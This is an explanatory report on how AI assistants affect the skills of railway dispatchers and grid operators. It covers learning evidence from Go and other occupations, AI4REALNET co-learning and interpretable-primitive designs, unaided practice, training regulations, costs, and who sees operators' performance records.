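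The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unplayed moves more often, and the quality of those moves improved. Professionals compete without the programs, so every game in effect tests their unaided skill. Four chess grandmasters had shown similar learning from AlphaZero on selected puzzles, but the Go records cover a whole profession at its normal work.

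Memorisation might account for part of this. Early in a game, a professional can play moves she has learned from a program without knowing why they are good, and the program that scores them will give her full marks. This would help a Go player win games, but it would not be much use to a dispatcher in an unfamiliar disruption. The increase in new moves makes pure copying less likely, though a move that is new in human records can still have been copied from a program. The programs also became available to all professionals at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar players without them. Better training or a stronger young generation could have contributed, although neither would easily explain the timing of the change.

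### What dispatchers share with these workers

The four occupations differ in several conditions that might affect learning. The table gives a rough comparison, with train dispatchers added.

| | Feedback on a decision | How often similar cases return | Time to decide | Chance to study the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | Rarely hear about a growth they missed | Many times a week | Minutes per inspection | A mark on a moving picture |
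| Support agents | The customer often replies within minutes | Often | A customer is waiting | They can read and reuse the text |
| Taxi drivers | Soon, but luck plays a large part | Whenever the taxi is empty | They decide while driving | A suggested route |
| Go players | The program can score every move afterwards | Openings return constantly | Limited in games, ample in study | As long as they like |
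| Train dispatchers | Often late, or in someone else's territory | Small delays daily, broken rails rarely | Minutes, between phone calls | Little during a busy shift |

Support agents and Go players showed the clearest gains. Both could examine the AI's answers and use them again soon, and both got fairly good feedback. But four cases are too few to tell which of these conditions mattered. Go players also had a strong reason to study because their opponents were studying too, and a dispatcher whose trains run on time doesn't have that competitive pressure.

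What a dispatcher learns or loses may therefore depend on which part of her work the assistant does. Conflict warnings put her in a similar position to an endoscopist. If she gets used to waiting for a warning, she may stop scanning the track diagram. When she and the software both miss a small conflict, she may never learn that she could have prevented the delay. The Polish study is too weak to predict how often this happens, but it is a good reason to check whether it happens to dispatchers.

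For small, recurring problems, the dispatcher is more like a support agent. Suppose the same commuter train leaves late every Friday and the assistant always suggests the same change of platform. She will see within minutes whether it works, and after a few weeks she will probably make the change herself when the assistant is down. But a broken rail between West and East might happen once a year, with different trains each time, so she will have little chance to try out what she learned from the last one.

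Dispatchers resemble Go players least during a busy shift. On a quiet night, a grid operator could use her simulator to examine several alternatives to the assistant's proposal, much as a Go player explores variations after a game. A rail dispatcher without a simulator couldn't do this, no matter how much time she had.

Railways could also easily repeat the outage study, because dispatching software sometimes fails and its logs should show when. They could start by comparing decisions during early and late outages, but the results would be harder to interpret than in a call centre. When the assistant fails, dispatchers may hold trains as a precaution, call in a supervisor or divide the work differently, and the same fault may have disabled other displays. Longer delays during later outages could mean that dispatchers had lost skill or that they had become more careful.

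## Ways to keep and build operators' skill

Support agents and Go players learned from AI when they could study its answers and reuse them soon afterwards. Dispatchers rarely get that chance during a shift, so someone has to build it into the assistant or schedule time for it. Researchers have proposed two designs, an assistant that prompts operators to learn and an AI split into small functions that operators direct, but have not yet tested either on operators. A railway can also have its dispatchers practise with the assistant off, though the evidence for practice is limited.

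### AI4REALNET and co-learning

Both designs come from AI4REALNET, whose partners include grid operators, the German and Swiss railways, the Portuguese air traffic organisation and several universities. Psychologists at FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, work on the human side. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its budget is about €4 million, according to Bessa (2026) in *AINETUS*. The project explores three arrangements: AI that assists a person, AI and a person who learn from each other, and AI that runs the network under a person's supervision.

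Co-learning needs separate work on the AI's learning and the dispatcher's. For the AI, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists methods including inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers what a person wants from her choices. If a dispatcher often holds freight trains to protect a connection, the software can learn to rank such plans higher. She doesn't have to learn anything for this to work, and she may even learn less, because the assistant will show her fewer plans that differ from her own.

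In *The supportive AI framework*, Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025) call it an impossible task for an operator to accept or reject an AI's recommended plan when it takes into account far more data than she can consider. They want AI to support her own thinking, learning, trust and motivation instead. The framework has four modes, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe.

| Mode | What the assistant does | Example with the blocked track |
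|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Gives information or an explanation | Shows that the yard switch sticks one time in five |
| Exploration | Lets the dispatcher try things out | Simulates sending the freight train first with the switch stuck |
| Animation | Prompts her to think | Asks where the train's tail will be if the switch sticks |
| Mirroring | Shows her patterns in her own behaviour | Shows that she held the freight train in 18 of the last 20 similar cases |

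"Animation" here means getting the operator to think, and nothing has to move on the screen.

*A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues, 2026) turns these modes into a design method. The method starts with what an operator should get better at, which can be decision-making or any of the three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). It combines each of these with the four phases of *Kolb's cycle*, a theory of learning from experience. A person has an experience, reflects on it, draws a general idea from it and tries the idea out, which leads to a new experience.

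This gives 16 combinations, and the paper suggests AI functions for each. For instance, the assistant could help an operator reflect on her perception by showing where she was looking when a conflict developed, or help her experiment with decisions by letting her try two plans in a simulated network. The method is useful because it directs attention to the missing phase. Dispatchers already have plenty of experiences, but little time to reflect on them and hardly any safe way to experiment.

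### A dispatcher whose forecasts are too optimistic

The following case is invented, but its functions come from the ones Hamouche and colleagues suggest for projection.

**Experience.** On a wet morning, one of the two tracks between West and East is closed again. At 7:45 a freight train is ready to leave East, and it is short enough that the yard switch doesn't matter. The commuter train, due at West at 7:58, is running ten minutes late, but the dispatcher expects it to make up five minutes and arrive at 8:03. The freight train would occupy the track until 8:05, and the passengers would miss their connection if they were delayed two more minutes, so she holds the freight train. The assistant displays two branching timelines. The commuter train reaches West at 8:03 in one and at 8:08 in the other.

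It arrives at 8:08, and the passengers miss their connection anyway. The freight train could have crossed first with three minutes to spare. Instead it leaves at about 8:16, 31 minutes late.

**Reflection.** When traffic is quiet, the assistant shows the dispatcher her forecast beside the actual time and asks which signs led her to expect 8:03. She remembers that this train usually makes up about five minutes on that stretch, but she hadn't thought about the rain.

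**General idea.** She suspects that late trains don't recover in wet weather. Mussi and colleagues recommend that at this phase AI should supply evidence for and against the person's own hypothesis. The assistant therefore sorts her last 40 forecasts by weather and calculates her average error:

$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{actual delay}_i - \text{predicted delay}_i)$$

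| Weather | Forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 28 | 0.5 minutes |
| Wet | 12 | 5.0 minutes |
| All | 40 | 1.9 minutes |

The split by weather shows that she is nearly right in dry conditions but badly wrong in the rain, while the overall figure would have shown only that she is a little optimistic.

She **experiments** by rerunning the morning in a simulation with the freight train going first. On the next wet day, she predicts that a late commuter train won't make up any time, and the assistant again compares her forecast with the result. She could also test why rain matters. If drivers brake earlier on wet rails, late trains shouldn't make up time on wet Sundays either. If rain instead slows boarding because more people take the train, a nearly empty train on a wet Sunday should still make up its five minutes.

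This only works if she enters her forecast before she sees the assistant's. Otherwise, the error figures mostly measure how closely she copies it. The assistant also needs enough cases. If individual errors have a standard deviation of three minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the 12 wet mornings runs from about 3 to 7 minutes. With only three wet mornings, it would run from about −2 to +12, and she could easily learn a pattern from the display that doesn't exist. The simulation will also reinforce the mistake she is trying to unlearn if its trains make up time in the rain.

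### How convincing is the learning cycle?

The paper by Hamouche and colleagues is conceptual. They haven't tested whether operators learn from any of these functions, and they describe a proof of concept as a future aim. Their main argument is that AI which only solves problems doesn't systematically support learning, just as pupils don't learn mathematics from a teacher who tells them the answers.

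Hamouche and colleagues are right to look beyond recommendations, and earlier experiments partly support them. People in the nutrition experiments learned only when they got no recommendation, but people given contrastive explanations learned something even with one. Operators in a control room that needs recommendations can therefore still learn.

A bigger problem is that some of the suggested functions do the learner's thinking for her. To help operators generalise from their decisions, the AI would draft a rule from successful cases, such as "if a train is late, expect it to make up five minutes, unless it is raining". A dispatcher who receives this rule is in much the same position as the pupil who is given the answer. Another suggested function prompts operators to write such rules themselves, which fits the argument better.

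A railway could compare the two fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half its dispatchers to write their own rules and the other half to receive drafted ones, then testing everyone's unaided forecasts on an unfamiliar line a few months later. If the groups did equally well, the drafted rules would be the better choice because they save time.

### Small functions that the dispatcher directs

In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) discuss AI that runs a network while a person supervises. They argue that explanations don't solve the supervisor's problem, because she is still passive and can't reconstruct how a complex system reached its decision. They propose replacing one large system with many *interpretable primitives*, a term from Wahde and Virgolin. These are small AI functions that work by themselves but whose purpose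 and workings people can easily understand. The dispatcher sets the strategy and priorities and decides which primitives to use.

Dettling and colleagues judge a possible primitive by three criteria:

- *Clarity of purpose*: a person who knows the context can tell from the name what the function is for and what it applies to.
- *Process transparency*: she can say what kind of action it performs and what information it needs, and can follow how it got its result without knowing the AI's internal workings.
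- *Granularity*: it is a complete piece of work that combines well with others, neither so large that it becomes opaque nor so small that she has to manage dozens of them.

To find primitives, researchers first interview and observe dispatchers to learn what they do and why. They then use hierarchical task analysis to break the work down, with the overall goal at the top and smaller and smaller subtasks below. Starting with the smallest subtasks, they rate each one low, medium or high on indicators for each of three criteria. If a subtask doesn't rate high on all three, they rate the larger task that contains it, and continue up the hierarchy until they find one that does.

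In the blocked-track case, looking up one train's planned route has a clear purpose and process, but it is too small a subtask because a dispatcher would have to request it separately for every train. The next task up is to identify the trains affected by the closure between 7:40 and 9:00. Dettling and colleagues consider this kind of task a good candidate. It needs only the planned routes, the location and the time window, and the rule is simply to include every train whose planned route crosses the closed stretch during that time.

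The dispatcher can also predict when this primitive will fail, because she knows its rule. For example, it will miss another train that a colleague has just sent onto the line if nobody has updated that train's planned route. She couldn't predict this with a system whose reasoning she doesn't know.

"Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor candidate for a primitive because it combines several actions and trade-offs. The software would have to find possible plans, predict the delays, and weigh a missed connection against a freight crew's hours. The word "best" leaves unstated which of these matters most. With primitives, the dispatcher would get the list of trains, the 20-minute crossing time and the crew's remaining hours from separate functions, and then choose the plan herself.

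The procedure has no step for a subtask that is already too complicated, because moving up the hierarchy only helps when a subtask is too small. It would be sensible to leave that branch of the work to the dispatcher or to split it further. Some of the most valuable AI functions may also never qualify as primitives. An assistant that compares thousands of reroutings at once can find plans nobody has thought of, which a set of small, transparent functions may not be able to do. A railway that used only primitives might therefore have longer delays and lose a source of new understanding.

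### Which work to keep

A task can satisfy all three criteria and still be one the dispatcher needs to practise, because the criteria cover whether she can understand the function, not what she will forget once she uses it. For example, "Estimate when this train will reach West" has a clear purpose, a transparent process and a convenient size, but experiments suggest that people lose the ability to make this kind of estimate when they stop making it.

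In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, another paper from the same group, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) rate what remains of a person's job after AI takes over part of it. A task rates high on *knowledge* if the person still regularly uses what she knows, and low if she rarely does. It rates high on *learning* if she gains experience, reflects on it and can test her ideas in practice. If the ratings are poor, the designers change the AI's functions and rate the job again before designing the screens.

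One example is a fictional company that plans heating and ventilation systems. AI could analyse the data from earlier projects, but the planners would then lose the background knowledge they need to check the result and design the next system. In the final version, the planners analyse the data without AI. When they propose a system, the AI lists evidence for and against it.

The equivalent for a dispatcher would be to let AI identify the affected trains but estimate the important arrival times herself before software checks them. Interviews with Swiss dispatchers are consistent with this, since the experts tried to understand a situation before looking for solutions. But the example is fictitious, and the paper doesn't test whether a job with high ratings keeps skill from declining.

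Designers may be able to give grid operators a more active role without splitting up the AI. GridOptions, the AI tool already in use at the grid operator TenneT, shows evidence for and against several options, but operators can't send information back to it. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to operators think aloud in two control-room sessions, then designed ways for them to steer GridOptions.

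After a sudden outage, an operator would restrict the search to one region and to actions that take less than five minutes, and the AI would quickly look for a plan within those limits. Later in the day, she could choose the setup of one substation, see what overload remains, and ask the AI for options at a second. For the next day, she could compare two conflicting forecasts and look for a plan that works under both.

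Working through a problem step by step might also teach the operator how the grid behaves, because she changes one thing at a time and sees the effect. The outage case gives her less chance to learn this, since she has little time to think about why the plan works. Koster and colleagues call their study a first step towards human-AI teaming, and they didn't measure skill.

### What the project has tested since

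Later AI4REALNET work has produced better software but so far little evidence about operators' skill. In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026) tested a dispatching method in Flatland, a railway simulation. Trains reserve track a short time ahead, and fixed rules settle conflicts between them. The method doesn't learn from data. Dispatchers can inspect the reasons for a decision and adjust the settings within limits, which makes the method somewhat similar to interpretable primitives. It got every train through in all five scenarios, whereas a simple comparison method ended in deadlock each time. Ließner and colleagues note that they included no real signalling or timetable constraints and ran no user studies.

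*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a software controller for the project's power grid benchmark, a simulated network with 186 lines. The researchers tested versions of the controller on 764 scenarios, removing one component at a time. This is a good way to learn which parts of a controller matter, but no person controls the grid in these tests.

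According to Bessa, the partners planned to combine the project's grid software on a machine at RTE in April 2026, with further releases in September 2026 and March 2027. Dettling and colleagues say that later stages will evaluate primitives for system performance and human acceptance. Neither measure would show whether operators keep their skills. Dispatchers may like a tool that makes them worse at working without it. Testing how well they work manually before and after using the tool would be a small addition to a study that already recruits them.

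### Practising without the assistant

Dispatchers can practice in three ways that don't require new AI. In simulator refreshers, they handle disruptions without the assistant and discuss the results with an instructor. In manual shifts, they run real traffic by hand for a few hours. They can also keep the assistant on but make their own plan before they see its advice.

All three restore some of the practice dispatchers lose to the assistant, but they provide different feedback. In the flight-planning experiment, students who alternated between the slide rule and the tablet ended up about as accurate as those who always worked by hand, but neither group did well without feedback. In a simulator, an instructor can stop the exercise, show a dispatcher that she forgot the yard switch and let her try again. If she forgets it on a manual shift, the switch will probably work that day and she won't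 learn of her mistake.

Huang and Vishnoi's equations can illustrate how much this might matter. With the invented rates from earlier, a dispatcher who handles one case in five by herself and doesn't think about the rest settles at a skill of 0.56. If good feedback made each unaided case teach three times as much, she would settle at

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.2}{0.30 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0.8} \approx 0.79$$

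In the model, that is as good as thinking through every case the assistant handles. It may therefore be easier to run good practice sessions than to keep dispatchers constantly attentive. But the factor of three is a guess, and a simulator day every few months provides much less practice than one case in five.

Simulators are best for practising rare and dangerous events, but Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen, so exercises need enough variety to teach general strategies. Manual shifts are better for learning the everyday details that a simulator leaves out, such as a driver who always brakes early. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible.

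Making a plan before seeing the advice is the least demanding of these methods, but its benefits are uncertain. In the nutrition experiments, choosing first didn't help people learn. But those participants were novices, and practice can preserve a skill even when it wouldn't teach it. An expert who makes her own plan before seeing every tenth recommendation at least keeps practicing, and the railway can regularly compare her plans with the assistant's.

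AI could reduce the effort some practice requires. Picault and Goubet (2026) note in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that experienced grid operators have little time to mentor newcomers. They suggest an AI assistant that runs several simulation tools for trainees, who could then explore how the grid behaves without first learning every program. They also hope the assistant will deepen users' understanding of the software. That would improve trainees' mental models of their tools, but they would still need exercises that test their knowledge of the grid.

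### What the rules require

The EU's licensing regulation for air traffic controllers, Regulation 2015/340, already requires refresher training in standard procedures, abnormal and emergency situations, and human factors. A controller must renew her authorisation to work at a particular unit at least every three years, and she can't go more than 90 days without using it.

The definition of abnormal situations includes degraded ones, so training with a failed assistant would fit well. The 90-day limit offers less protection against skill loss, because a controller who approves an AI's plans every day is using her authorisation even if she makes few decisions herself. Refresher courses could adapt exercises from the trainee curriculum that Carvell and colleagues used.

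EU Regulation 2017/1485 requires electricity transmission operators to keep training their control-room staff after the initial course. In North America, the reliability standard PER-005-2 requires companies responsible for certain critical grid limits to provide emergency training with a simulator or similar technology. A storm exercise can satisfy such a rule even if staff use the AI assistant throughout. To protect unaided skill, a company would have to specify which aids its instructors switch off and how well staff must perform without them.

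### What practice costs

If a railway gives each of its 40 dispatchers one simulator day every three months, the training takes 160 working days a year, or about three-quarters of a full-time job, plus the instructors' time. Even this may be difficult for a control room that is short of staff. If a dispatcher also spends ten minutes per shift reflecting on the assistant's questions, someone else has to take her calls.

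Manual shifts take less staff time but make the traffic worse. If working by hand lowered the score by ten points, as it did in the British signalling simulation, and dispatchers did it one shift in twenty, the average score would fall by half a point. If the practice raised their score without the assistant by ten points, and the assistant was unavailable for one shift in a hundred, the average gain would be only a tenth of a point.

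Ordinary punctuality alone, then, wouldn't justify these manual shifts. The case for them depends on rare events in which the assistant fails during a serious disruption or recommends something dangerous, and a capable dispatcher prevents hours of chaos. The shifts are much like insurance, and a railway can't easily judge whether they are worthwhile without knowing how much skill its dispatchers are losing.

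The risks also differ between control rooms. Holding a freight train too long during a practice hour is annoying, but a grid operator in an emergency or an ambulance call handler should see the best advice available. These operators should practise under time pressure in a simulator and keep live practice for calmer cases. Their employers should tell them when the assistant will be off, because switching it off secretly could damage their trust in it. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about artificial failures.

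### Who gets to see the mirror

Mirroring requires the assistant to record what the dispatcher does. Hamouche and colleagues suggest functions such as maps of where operators look, displays of how optimistic their forecasts are, and comparisons with coworkers. Other projects also monitor the operator's state. CODA, an air traffic project, predicts controllers' mental state so that its system can adjust how the work is shared. It reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, along with positive feedback from controllers, but these results don't concern learning.

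A record that helps a dispatcher improve could also help her manager decide whom to promote or discipline. If she suspects this, she has good reason to protect herself, perhaps by copying the assistant's forecasts or adding five minutes to all of her own. In the rain example, adding five minutes would reduce her average error on wet days to zero and make her four and a half minutes too pessimistic on dry ones. The display would then hide the belief about wet days that it was supposed to correct.

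A railway could avoid some of this by letting only the dispatcher see her own record and giving managers figures for the whole control room. It would probably get more honest forecasts. But it would need to agree with staff in advance what happens if a private record suggests that someone can no longer run the line safely when the assistant fails.
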